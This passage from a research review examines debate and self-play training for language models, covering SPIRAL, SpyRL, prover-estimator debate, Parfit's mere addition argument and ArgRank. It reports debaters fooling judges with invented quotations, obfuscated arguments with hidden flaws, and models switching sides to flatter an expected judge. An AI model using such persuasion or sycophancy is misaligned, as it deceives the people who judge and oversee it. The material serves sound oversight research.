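The SPIRAL models that gained most were base models, which are trained to continue text but have little or no training in following instructions. A base model may be able to solve a problem but fail to give its answer in the format the grading software requires. Almost any training that teaches a fixed format could therefore raise its score.

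The game results suggest that this was a real problem. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games and 21.5% of its poker games. A random player won more, 24.5% and 31.3%, so the base model was probably failing to give legal moves. A model with ordinary instruction training and no practice at the games won an average of 57.6% over six games, close to the 59.5% of the model trained on all three training games. On the reasoning benchmarks, the two models in the table that already had further training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points from self-play.

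Other comparisons suggest that formatting is not the whole explanation. Imitating expert games should also teach a model to lay out its reasoning and state a move, yet self-play added another 4.8 points for the smallest model. Playing against random opponents should teach the format too, but it made the model worse at reasoning. Against a fixed opponent, a model's win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but its benchmark scores improved at first and then levelled off. Similarly, the DeepMind team found that frozen critics did no better than no critic.

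Liu and colleagues also tried to identify what the model had learned. They had GPT-4.1 look for three habits in 290 game transcripts and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked case by case in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. This is weak evidence that the habits came from the games, because working case by case is a common way to solve mathematics problems.

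Longer answers probably do not explain the gains in Debate, Train, Evolve, since the reward favours short ones. The reward for correct formatting is a more plausible explanation. However, when Srivastava and colleagues fine-tuned models to copy the answers from the discussions, which should also have taught them the format, two of the three models did worse than before on GSM-Plus.

It is less clear that the discussion itself matters. Training only on questions that led to at least one round of criticism gave an average accuracy 4.4 points lower than training on all questions, including those on which the models agreed immediately, but the smaller training set could explain the difference. A better test would reward another copy of the model for matching a majority vote taken before any discussion, but the main experiments do not include this test.

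Independent replications would help settle how large these effects are. SpyRL supports one part of SPIRAL, its correction for some roles being easier than others. With this correction, SpyRL's average score on seven reasoning benchmarks rose from 41.4 to 50.4, and without it the score fell to 37.5. But SpyRL does not replicate the transfer from games to mathematics, and it is not fully independent of SPIRAL, because Bo Liu of the National University of Singapore worked on both methods.

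### Using other models' arguments

Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning trains a model to weigh arguments rather than to win with them. The model attempts a mathematics problem eight times. In the version that worked best, the training program shows the model two of these attempts in random order, one with the most common answer and one with the second most common. The model then answers again. The answer key determines the reward for both the first attempts and the later answers.

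A simplified mathematical model in the paper shows why this skill matters. It treats a model's belief as a set of points spread over the possible answers. Reading other models' answers adds points to those answers, and the model's own criticism adds more. If p is the share of points on the right answer, the expected change in p after one round is

δ / (S + C).

Here S is the number of points before the round and C is the number added. The term δ is how many more critical points the right answer gets, on average, than it would if the model distributed them according to its existing beliefs.

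Suppose a model has 10 points, 6 of them on the right answer. It reads five answers from other models, worth one point each, and on average three are right. Its own criticism adds 2 points, of which 1.6 go to the right answer on average. Its existing belief of 60% would have put 1.2 there, so δ is 0.4. The expected share on the right answer rises by 0.4/17, from 60% to about 62.4%. If δ were zero, the expected share would stay at 60%, because the other models' answers are also right 60% of the time.

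Liu, Chen and colleagues compared their method with ordinary answer-key training on the same problems. This controls for formatting better than a comparison with an untrained model would. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests, first for one model answering alone and then for five copies that vote after a round of discussion.

| Model | Alone, ordinary training | Alone, self-debate training | Five copies, ordinary training | Five copies, self-debate training |
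|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.8 | 32.3 | 33.6 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 51.1 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 52.7 | 56.3 | 53.6 | 61.6 |

After ordinary training, the largest model's accuracy was 0.6 points lower with discussion than with a vote on the first answers. After self-debate training, it was 4.9 points higher with discussion. However, some of the improvement may come from extra practice, because self-debate training adds four or eight answers per problem to the original eight.

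The two smaller models also did better in other kinds of discussion, such as one where a central model combines everyone's answers, but every test was in competition mathematics. This training might be more useful for a judge than for a debater, because it teaches a model to tell sound reasoning from unsound. A developer could train a judge this way on mathematics and then check whether it resists misleading arguments in another subject, which the experiments did not do.

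The DeepMind mathematics runs provide the most relevant evidence on whether skill at winning arguments carries over. Kenton and colleagues found that a model's reward differed less between its training problems and new ones when a judge gave the reward than when the answer key did. But a judge's votes reward correct mathematics as well as persuasion, so this does not show that persuasion alone carries over better. Still, some of the DeepMind model's tactics could work outside mathematics. Alice's habit of writing in the judge's voice and Bob's use of invented quotations do not depend on the subject, although quibbling about whether a number is real or complex would be of little use in history. Persuasive habits might therefore carry over to a new subject more easily than the knowledge needed to be right about it.

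### Voters who can be fooled

In SpyRL, five players each summarize the same text. One of them, the spy, gets a copy with a continuous 20% section masked. The players then read all five summaries and vote on which one the spy wrote. The program chose the spy, so it can check each vote without an answer key for the summaries.

A player earns reward for identifying the spy when voting and for attracting few votes when writing. Suppose the spy gets three votes, one ordinary player gets two and the other three get none. The ordinary players average half a vote each. If both constants in the reward formula are 1, the spy's reward is −(3 − 0.5) = −2.5. The four ordinary players split the 2.5 points the spy lost, getting 0.625 each, and then gain or lose according to how their votes compare with their average. The player with two votes ends up with 0.625 − 1.5 = −0.875 and the others with 0.625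 + 0.5 = 1.125, so the five rewards add up to zero.

Like debaters, the writers therefore face readers they can persuade. But these readers are better placed than the judge in most debate experiments, because four of the five have the complete text and they train throughout on votes that the program can check. When Wang and colleagues played the game with mathematics and stopped training the voters, accuracy on MATH500 levelled off at about 72%, compared with 79.5% when voters and writers both trained. They think the frozen voters could no longer tell the increasingly sophisticated answers apart. Debate on questions without an answer key has no equivalent of the known spy to keep the judge improving.

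To check that votes reflected quality, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank the players' work in 100 games for each of two tasks, summaries and stories. Players with more votes produced worse work on average. Ten doctoral students also compared stories without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on the other. These results suggest that the voters did not just reward tricks, but they do not establish that the writing was truthful. The same model also plays the spy, so training rewards it for filling a gap in its knowledge with a convincing guess.

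SpyRL also provides a direct test of transfer between tasks. GPT-4o compared each trained model's work with that of the untrained Qwen3-4B, on a task the trained model had not practised:

| Trained on | Tested on | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | summaries (five datasets) | 51.8% to 56.1% |
| Mathematics | summaries (five datasets) | 41.7% to 45.6% |
| Summaries | stories (overall) | 59.1% |
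| Mathematics | stories (overall) | 40.9% |

Training on summaries improved stories, especially their coherence and consistency. Training on mathematics made both summaries and stories worse, although it improved scores on tests of science and general knowledge.

The transfer from stories to summaries is weaker than it looks, because the untrained model wins slightly more than half of the comparisons even against itself (50.9% to 52.4% on the same five datasets, according to another table). Relative to that baseline, the story-trained model gained nothing on one dataset, 0.3 points on another and at most 4.9 points on the rest.

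Training carried over much better when the subject changed but the task stayed the same. Wang and colleagues trained a model to summarise medical papers and tested it on legislative bills, where it won 69.5% of comparisons with the untrained model, compared with 54.8% when the untrained model was matched against itself. If debate training behaves similarly, it may carry over to new subjects more easily than to new kinds of work. But good summaries of bills and medical papers have much in common, while a sound argument in ethics may have little in common with a proof.

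### The missing experiment

Studies support a link between winning a debate and being right only within particular tasks. Khan and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues found the link for questions about stories, and Kenton and colleagues tested their model on the same kind of mathematics problems it had trained on. Debate without training gave weaker results outside reading comprehension, so the link may not hold when the task changes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes the critic's advantage over the judge as a condition for debate to help, and that advantage may also exist in one subject but not another.

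There seems to be no published study that trains debaters with a judge in one subject and then measures their truthfulness in another, but research on debate training is growing quickly and one may exist. Kenton and colleagues plan to test debate on tasks that software cannot grade and to check whether it reduces deception and sycophancy.

Such an experiment could start with four copies of one model and train them on the same mathematics problems, with equal numbers of attempts:

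| Copy | Reward during training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | votes from a frozen judge, after a critic speaks | the method to test |
| No critic | votes from the same judge | shows what the critic adds |
| Answer key | agreement with the correct answer | shows how far ordinary reasoning practice carries over |
| Random votes | votes unrelated to the answer, with the same format rules | shows the effect of format and length |

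The experimenters would fix every setting during the mathematics training, then test the copies on a second subject, such as graduate-level biology. Another group would hold the answer key for that subject. The judge should know some biology, but less than the debaters.

To test reasoning, each copy of the model answers the new questions alone. If the copy trained on debate beats only the copy trained on random votes, it has learned more than a format. If it also beats the copy trained with an answer key, debate has taught it something that ordinary practice did not.

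**Arguing and the judge.** Each copy defends answers that the experimenters assign, half of them wrong, against the same untrained critic. This separates skill at arguing from skill at finding the answer. The acceptance rates for right and wrong answers then show whether a copy has become more persuasive and whether the judge has become easier to fool. If the debates are independent, about 670 right and 670 wrong answers per version would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when the gap between these rates falls from 30 points to 20, as in the history example.

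A model can know the right answer and argue for another, so measuring accuracy is not enough to test truthfulness. The experimenters could ask each copy of the model for its answer with no judge and no reward, then see how often it defends a different answer before the judge when it chooses its own side. Biologists could also check a sample of the arguments for false claims and invented quotations.

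The experimenters could continue the debate training on biology, still without using the answer key. If the judge tends to vote for correct answers there, the model's accuracy should rise. Otherwise, its reward will rise while its accuracy stays level or falls.

The experimenters should repeat the training several times from different random starts, and also run the experiment in reverse, from biology to mathematics. The choice of subjects matters, since SpyRL found that training on mathematics made a model worse at writing. Its table of transfer results doesn't include the effect of training on writing on mathematics.

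## What debate requires of a question, and whether philosophical questions provide it

Debate training can improve a model's answers in a new subject only if the judge's votes favour right answers there, and this depends partly on the subject's questions. In theory, debaters narrow a large claim down to a small one that a weak judge can settle correctly without understanding the large one. Mathematics and reading comprehension have many such small claims. Philosophy has some too, but its main disputes usually depend on claims that such a judge can't settle.

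### What the 2018 theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues explain the narrowing with an example in which the question is how many primes there are below 1,000, and the judge can only add, subtract and test whether one number is prime. The answer is 168, but Alice says 169 because she has wrongly counted 861. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, so she says 95 below 500 and 74 from 500 up. Bob replies that the upper count is wrong. Alice splits it into 37 and 37, Bob picks the part from 750 up, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge finds that 861 is 3 × 287, so Alice loses. If she had said 168 and split it correctly, Bob would have had no false count to pick.

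The theorem generalises this example. Let q be the question, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on the debaters' statements in order, and H the judge, a quick procedure that outputs 1 for "yes". Alice can always win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice has a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a second statement, and so on until the judge says yes. If Alice makes one statement and nobody replies, the judge can settle only questions whose answers are quick to check once somebody has found them. Longer debates can settle harder questions. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question (as some fixed power of it), debate can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns.

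The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that a debater always finds a winning statement if one exists. Irving and colleagues therefore give their idealised debaters unlimited computing power. They also choose the judge to fit the problem, so the final check is correct by construction. They call the result an analogy and do not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

A judge who makes mistakes easily breaks the guarantee, because debaters choose which small claim the judge sees, and one false belief can then decide a large question. If the judge in the example believed that 861 was prime, Alice would win with her false total. A judge who tested one number at random would pick 861 about once in a thousand tries, but this debate always ends at 861.

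### Flaws that nobody can find

Limited computing power creates a different problem for real debaters. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model may reach an answer through a short calculation, while the version that a person could check is far too long to write out. The debaters can then explore only a small part of the long version, which may not reveal a mistake.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people at OpenAI in 2019 about short but confusing physics questions. The dishonest debaters often avoided giving a precise answer, or made an ambiguous claim and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The team introduced new rules to deal with these tactics, but another tactic remained, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater presents a long argument with a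 few flawed steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number whose two prime factors nobody has publicly identified. A standard test shows that it has prime factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, because none lies below some number X and none lies above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number. If the honest debater says only that one of them is false, the dishonest debater can likewise say that the proof behind the standard test must contain a mistake, without saying where.

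Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this particular trick. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they could construct such arguments for every question they had been studying. The debater starts with any answer, true or false, and picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues for the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the false answer.

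Honest arguments looked much the same. In two honest examples, the researchers already had around 30 claims after expanding less than half of the argument. The largest disagreement about any final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the judge to search for mistakes, or robust enough to still hold despite a few.

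### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one and only estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains if she is right about the direction and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to the size of Bob's error.

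Suppose Alice's argument needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, but one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero and each subclaim 90%, which is consistent if exactly one is false. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so hiding the flaw does not help her.

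If all ten subclaims are true and Bob gives the same probabilities, Alice gains 0.1 whichever one she picks. Her reward for honesty is small because Bob was wrong about each subclaim by only 10 percentage points, compared with 100 for the main claim. If the debate continues for several levels, his error can shrink at each one, so the protocol makes each round worth more than the last.

How fast the error can shrink depends on the argument's stability, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If the conclusion requires ten subclaims to all be true, ρ is 10. Their example of a more stable claim is that most published studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies do, ρ is 4 however many studies there are, because a few bad studies cannot change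 the majority.

For an argument d levels deep, an honest prover's average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. The smaller the payoff, the more debates it takes to distinguish honesty from dishonesty in training. The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly.

If the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol may reject a true conclusion, but the estimator can still defeat a false one. The proof shows that such an estimator exists and uses somewhat more computation than the prover. It does not show that training will find one, because the procedure in the proof uses the true answers, so nobody can run it. The bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. In July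 2026, a revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator with this protocol on QuALITY questions. Both started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided whether the final subclaims were true. The estimator trained in every iteration to match those verdicts, and the prover trained by reinforcement learning in every fifth iteration.

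Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted from the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the story.

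Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what reinforcement learning can find, and describe it as structural rather than a matter of scale. Their evidence does not establish this. The prover hardly changed during training, so the experiment could not show how a model that responded to the incentives would behave. They also list small models, shallow debates and the lack of any measure of obfuscation among their limitations, and say that the results do not refute the protocol. The more useful finding is that assumptions that look harmless in the theory can fail on ordinary reading comprehension, including the assumptions that the estimator gives sensible probabilities and that subclaims bear on the claim above them.

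### What philosophical questions offer

In the QuALITY debates, debaters quoted from a story the judge could not read. Some philosophical questions also depend on a text. In a dispute about what Kant wrote, debaters can quote him and software can check the quotations, but no passage settles whether he was right. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin is never revealed, and the truth of a moral premise may be similarly hidden. The lack of a text does not rule out debate training, since the mathematics experiments produced gains with nothing hidden from the judge.

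Those experiments relied on each question having one right answer. Barnes and colleagues required this of their physics questions, but while preparing the dishonest side's case, they found that several promising questions were ambiguous and that another answer was quite reasonable. Philosophical questions are normally like this, and philosophers disagree about whether some of them have a single right answer at all.

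Philosophy does better on another of the team's requirements, that debaters know the answer through understanding rather than observation. A question about slinky springs caused trouble because videos showed what the springs did, but nobody on the team could explain it. Philosophers usually support their answers with reasons rather than observations.

Debate also helped most when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without an answer key, researchers cannot measure that advantage on a whole philosophical question, but they could measure parts of it, such as the ability to spot an invalid inference. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates that current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. If this impression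 is right, these models could help beginners or weaker models judge arguments, but would help professionals less.

A critic's job is easier if flaws are easier to see than to avoid. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, since it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit did excellent work than to match it. But a critic can deny a premise of almost any philosophical argument, good or bad. When DeepMind's critic quibbled about the wording of a mathematics problem, a capable judge could solve the problem and see whether the objection mattered. In philosophy, the debaters may disagree about whether an objection matters, because a dispute over what a word means can be trivial or can refute the argument.

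The remaining condition is that the judge can settle the small claims. This matters for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 the alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched a safety case for a model trained by debate to do AI research. The team expects a judge's random errors to average out over training but worries about systematic ones. Judging a small philosophical claim often requires an intuition about an imaginary case, and if most judges share a mistaken intuition, averaging their verdicts will not remove the error.

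UK AISI also warns that debate may miss some truths that people learn from many examples and cannot defend step by step. Barnes and Christiano similarly say that experts can be justifiably 90% confident far more often than they can write an argument a layperson could check. A philosopher's sense that a theory will turn out to have problems may be this kind of knowledge.

Philosophical arguments also tend to need all their premises. Suppose a judge gives each of three premises an 80% chance of being true. The chance that all three are true is then 51% if they are independent, and could be as low as 40% if they are not. A debater can therefore make every premise look likely and still leave the conclusion in doubt.

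### The mere addition argument

A judge could settle some of the claims in an argument that Parfit made famous in the 1980s. The argument compares three populations. In the invented figures below, a life at zero is on the border of being worth living.

| Population | People and their welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| A+ | the same 100 people at 100, and 100 others at 40 | 14,000 | 70 |
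| B | 200 people at 75 | 15,000 | 75 |

Suppose Alice argues that B is not worse than A. Her first premise is that A+ is not worse than A, since it only adds people whose lives are worth living and affects nobody else. Her second is that B is better than A+, since it has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. Her third is that "worse than" is transitive, so if one population is worse than a second and the second is worse than a third, the first is worse than the third.

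The conclusion follows. A+ is worse than B, so if B were worse than A, A+ would also be worse than A, which the first premise rules out. A judge can check this reasoning without holding any view on population ethics.

Alice then repeats the argument ten times. Each time, the population doubles and welfare falls by a quarter, which leaves 102,400 people with lives at about 5.6. She concludes that this population is not worse than A either. Parfit called this kind of conclusion repugnant, because it implies that enough barely worthwhile lives make up for the loss of all the very good ones.

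Bob can now point out that Alice wrongly treats "not worse than" as always transitive. A career in law may be neither better nor worse than one in music, and the same may be true of a slightly better-paid career in law. The original law career is then not worse than the music career, and the music career is not worse than the better-paid law career, but the original law career is plainly worse than the better-paid one. Alice's argument needs the unstated premise that, of any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good.

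Alice can repair the argument by making the original 100 people in A+ slightly better off, at 101, and claiming that A+ is *better* than A. B still has the higher total and average, and "better than" comparisons can be chained together if her third premise is true. The conclusion that the huge population is better than A now follows validly from her premises. The exchange has improved the argument, and a judge could have followed every part of it.

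Bob therefore has to reject a premise. He might say that A+ is worse than A because its average is lower. Alice replies that, by this standard, adding one person at −90 to a world of 100 people in agony at −100 is an improvement, because the average rises to about −99.9. The judge can confirm the arithmetic. Bob can accept this consequence, change his view, or attack the second premise by saying that B loses the best things in the lives of the people in A. He can also deny that "better than" is transitive.

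The debate has established that Alice's three premises are inconsistent with the claim that the huge population is not better than A. It has not established which of these four claims is false. The dispute over RSA-2048 also involved two claims that could not both be true, but somebody could settle it by finding a factor. The judge could not use a calculation of that kind to determine whether A+ is better than A.

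UK AISI also worries that a dishonest debater could win by changing the meaning of a term during the debate. In the first round, "worth living" describes people at 40, whom the judge may imagine as fairly content. By the last round it describes people at 5.6. If the judge sees only one small claim from the end of the debate, the change may go unnoticed. Barnes and colleagues' rules, unlike prover-estimator debate, include a defence called cross-examination, in which a debater can ask a copy of the opponent from an earlier round what it meant. The copy does not know where the debate went afterwards, so it cannot choose the most convenient meaning.

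### Whether a judge could know which premise to accept

Kenton and colleagues warn that in subjective domains without an "objective truth anchor", a model judge may be much worse at distinguishing sound arguments from persuasive or flattering ones. This is a prediction, since they tested only mathematics, but even there their judge was fairly easy to fool.

The UK AISI team limits its safety case to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, where it expects moral and emotional biases to matter less, and excludes questions that involve value judgements. The team also doubts that we can learn much about human judgement on questions whose answers nobody can verify by testing it in mathematics. This doesn't show that debate about values must fail, but the exclusion suggests that even researchers who are hopeful about debate see such questions as harder for it.

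Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic, because people seem to know many things that nobody can verify. We know that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with false traces of a longer past. He also thinks philosophers have learned some less obvious things, for example that average utilitarianism, the view Bob appealed to above, is false. Evolution did not select people for philosophical ability, yet they acquired some. He argues that a model could plausibly learn or imitate whatever allows people to know such things. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

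One reply is that moral truths may be facts about what people would value after careful reflection, which would explain why people have some insight into them. Bentham's Bulldog answers that this would make the task easier for a model, since it could investigate what people would value. Another reply is that a system may need to feel pain to understand why pain is bad. He points out that models trained on human writing already give the answer that pain is bad, and suggests building conscious systems if consciousness turns out to be necessary.

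He takes more seriously a third possibility, that careful reflection only makes beliefs more consistent. In the mere addition debate, a person who accepts the huge population and a person who rejects the first premise can both be consistent. If one of them started from a false intuition, further reasoning may never reveal it.

His argument makes it plausible that a model could come to know philosophical truths, but debate training needs a judge whose votes favour true premises over false ones after both debaters have done their best to persuade it. A judge with some philosophical insight might manage this on average. But its biases would also affect its votes, so training would reward the debater for appealing to them as well as to insight.

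### What the reward would still teach

Philosophical debates still provide some training signal, because a judge can check parts of them. Depending on what the experimenters ask the judge, the reward can favour valid inferences, accurate quotations, consistent use of terms, and correct claims about what a position implies.

Suppose they ask whether B is better than A, and the judge finds the answer "yes" repugnant. Alice writes four arguments, and training compares the judge's votes for them:

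| Alice's argument | Votes for Alice | Compared with all four | Compared with the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No", valid | 0.90 | +0.425 | +0.15 |
| "No", invalid | 0.60 | +0.125 | −0.15 |
| "Yes", valid | 0.30 | −0.175 | +0.10 |
| "Yes", invalid | 0.10 | −0.375 | −0.10 |

The judge in this invented example prefers the valid argument on each side. But training on all four arguments together makes the invalid "no" more likely and the valid "yes" less likely, so Alice mainly learns to agree with the judge. If the program compares only arguments for the same answer, it favours the valid one each time and doesn't reward Alice for changing sides.

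The experimenters could also ask a narrower question, such as whether Alice's premises imply her conclusion. That question has a right answer, and software could check it if people can put the argument into formal language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that debaters prove their mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for the less precise ones. In the mere addition debate, a model trained this way could learn to catch the faulty chain of "not worse than" comparisons, repair it and work out what each reply commits Bob to. But the reward would still push the model towards whatever its judge finds convincing about whether A+ is better than A.

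## Debate on questions that have no answer key

At least four projects have applied debate or structured discussion to questions with no answer key, but none trained debaters on philosophical questions with a model judge. SpyRL also trained models to write stories, which have no correct version, but its program could check every vote against the spy's known identity.

| Project | Did the researchers train debaters? | What earns reward | What the researchers measured |
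|---|---|---|---|
| DebateGPT | yes | a score for how well a side's statements support one another | agreement with human verdicts, wins over the untrained model |
| Debaters' own beliefs | no | nothing | the judge's verdicts, ratings of arguments |
| Dialogue between characters | no | nothing | preferences between pairs of answers |
| Interpretive debate | no | nothing | one comparison of two explanations, made by hand |

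### A score for statements that fit together

In *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I* (2023), Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues set out to automate both the debating and the judging. Their score, ArgRank, treats a debate as a network of statements and rates each side by the support its statements receive.

The program first takes every pair of statements and estimates whether one supports the other. It uses a natural language inference model, which has learned from human labels to tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If s and c are the model's raw scores for support and contradiction, the link between the two statements has the weight

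exp(s) / (exp(s) + exp(c)).

A weight near 1 means strong support, a weight near 0 means contradiction, and 0.5 is neutral. The program calculates a weight in each direction, because "Rex is a poodle" supports "Rex is a dog" but not the other way around.

It then runs PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, in which a page ranks highly if highly ranked pages link to it. The program gives every statement the same starting rating, then repeatedly redistributes each statement's rating to the others in proportion to the weights until the ratings settle.

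Suppose Alice and Bob have made two statements each, with these invented weights:

| Statement passing on authority | Weight to its own side's other statement | Weight to each opposing statement |
|---|---|---|
| Either of Alice's | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Either of Bob's | 0.50 | 0.25 |

All four statements start at 0.25. After one round, each of Alice's has 0.80 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.325, and each of Bob's has 0.175. The ratings settle at about 0.357 and 0.143. ArgRank averages the ratings on each side and scales the results to add up to 1, which gives Alice 0.71 and Bob 0.29. (PageRank also gives every statement a small fixed share, which this example leaves out.)

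Alice wins because her statements support each other and Bob's do not. The calculation does not depend on whether any of the statements is true. A statement supports its own paraphrase, so Alice could beat two unrelated facts from Bob by making one false claim and rewording it.

Scoring statements in pairs also misses arguments that need several premises. "The café is closed on Mondays" and "Today is Monday" together refute "The café is open today", but neither does alone. The mere addition argument has the same structure, because none of Alice's three premises supports her conclusion without the others. A debater could put the whole argument into one statement, but then the score depends on whether the inference model can process it correctly.

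Bricman and colleagues tested this ability on 100 valid and 100 invalid arguments. One valid argument says that if the dog detects an intruder, it barks; it is not barking, so it has not detected one. The invalid version starts from the same rule but says that the dog has not detected an intruder, so it is not barking. The researchers measured how well the models' scores separated valid from invalid arguments, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The smallest model scored about 0.7 and the largest about 0.48. When the researchers rearranged the sentences to describe, for instance, a dog that falls silent when it detects an intruder, models of every size were close to guessing.

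The researchers conclude that the models follow common sense rather than logical form. This is a serious fault in a score for philosophical debate, where a good argument often leads validly from plausible premises to a conclusion that sounds wrong. An argument like this could get a low ArgRank score because of its conclusion.

### What DebateGPT learned

To train DebateGPT, Bricman and colleagues had one model write all sides of many debates, each with a random number of parties and rounds. ArgRank scored each party, and training made the model more likely to write the kinds of statements that scored well. The updated model then wrote new debates, and the process repeated.

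A party's reward could also depend on how the others did. If Alice scores 0.8 and Bob 0.2, and the program drew a weight of 1.1 for Alice's own score and −0.3 for Bob's, her reward is 1.1 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.82. If the weight on Bob's score were positive, she might gain by helping him. The program also added a few neutral "facts" to the network, so that a party would do better if its claims fitted them. These were meant to connect the debates to the world, but the program generated them too, and the researchers describe no check that they were true.

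The results were poor. ArgRank matched the majority verdict of three team members in 19 of 35 debates (54%). An older method from the study of argumentation matched it in 28, although a person had to translate each debate into formal language and decide which premises to prefer. The trained model beat its untrained version in 59% of 64 debates. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 17% of the time.

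Even a clearer win would show at most that the model had learned to raise its ArgRank score, because ArgRank apparently decided these contests too. The score does reflect some difference between texts, since larger GPT-2 models mostly beat smaller ones, but that difference could be fluency. ArgRank also has the same weakness as a frozen judge when used as a reward, because its inference model never changes and a debater could learn which sentences that model tends to link.

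### Whether coherence leads to truth

Bricman's team also asked whether a perfect version of the system would find the truth. They propose that a claim is true if and only if there is no coherent challenge to it. The first half, that a true claim has no coherent challenge, follows from their use of "challenge" to mean a reason to think a claim false. The other half is that every false claim has a coherent challenge, even if nobody has found it yet. They show that, with a few assumptions, this amounts to the principle of sufficient reason, the old philosophical view that every fact has an explanation.

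They find the principle hard to doubt but concede that they cannot prove it without circular reasoning. They also concede that a powerful enough machine might invent an entire universe to support a false claim. Every statement in it would be consistent with the others, so only access to the real universe would expose the mistake.

It is unclear what such access would be for moral premises. ArgRank is far from a perfect measure of coherence, and even a perfect one would rate both sides of the mere addition debate highly, since people on both sides can be consistent.

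### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) handled the lack of an answer key differently, by measuring what the debaters believed instead of what was true. The case for debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Earlier experiments tested this claim by making one debater defend a wrong answer, but a debater that sincerely believes the wrong answer is not lying.

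The researchers started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas but also matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times, required a clear stance, and took each model's most common answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, leaving 145.

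This procedure finds stable answers, but the researchers admit that it is a fairly weak test of belief. A model may repeat an answer because its developer trained it to. Dropping the questions on which models wavered probably also removed many of the hard ones. Some of the remaining questions are barely controversial, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they do not have.

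Before some of the debates, a model read a description of a judge whose views conflicted with the model's own, then chose a side. The models often abandoned their belief for the side they expected this judge to favor, but rarely did so without a description. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, held none of these views because its instructions were to be objective.

To find out who persuaded the judge, Carro and colleagues also ran debates in which both sides wrote at the same time and each model argued for both answers. All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, both in these debates and when they argued alone as consultants. The researchers take this as support for the claim that lying is harder.

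However, when GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it preferred the ones that went against the writer's beliefs, rating them as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers call this a paradox and suggest that defending a position the writer does not hold may take more elaborate arguments, as lying does for people.

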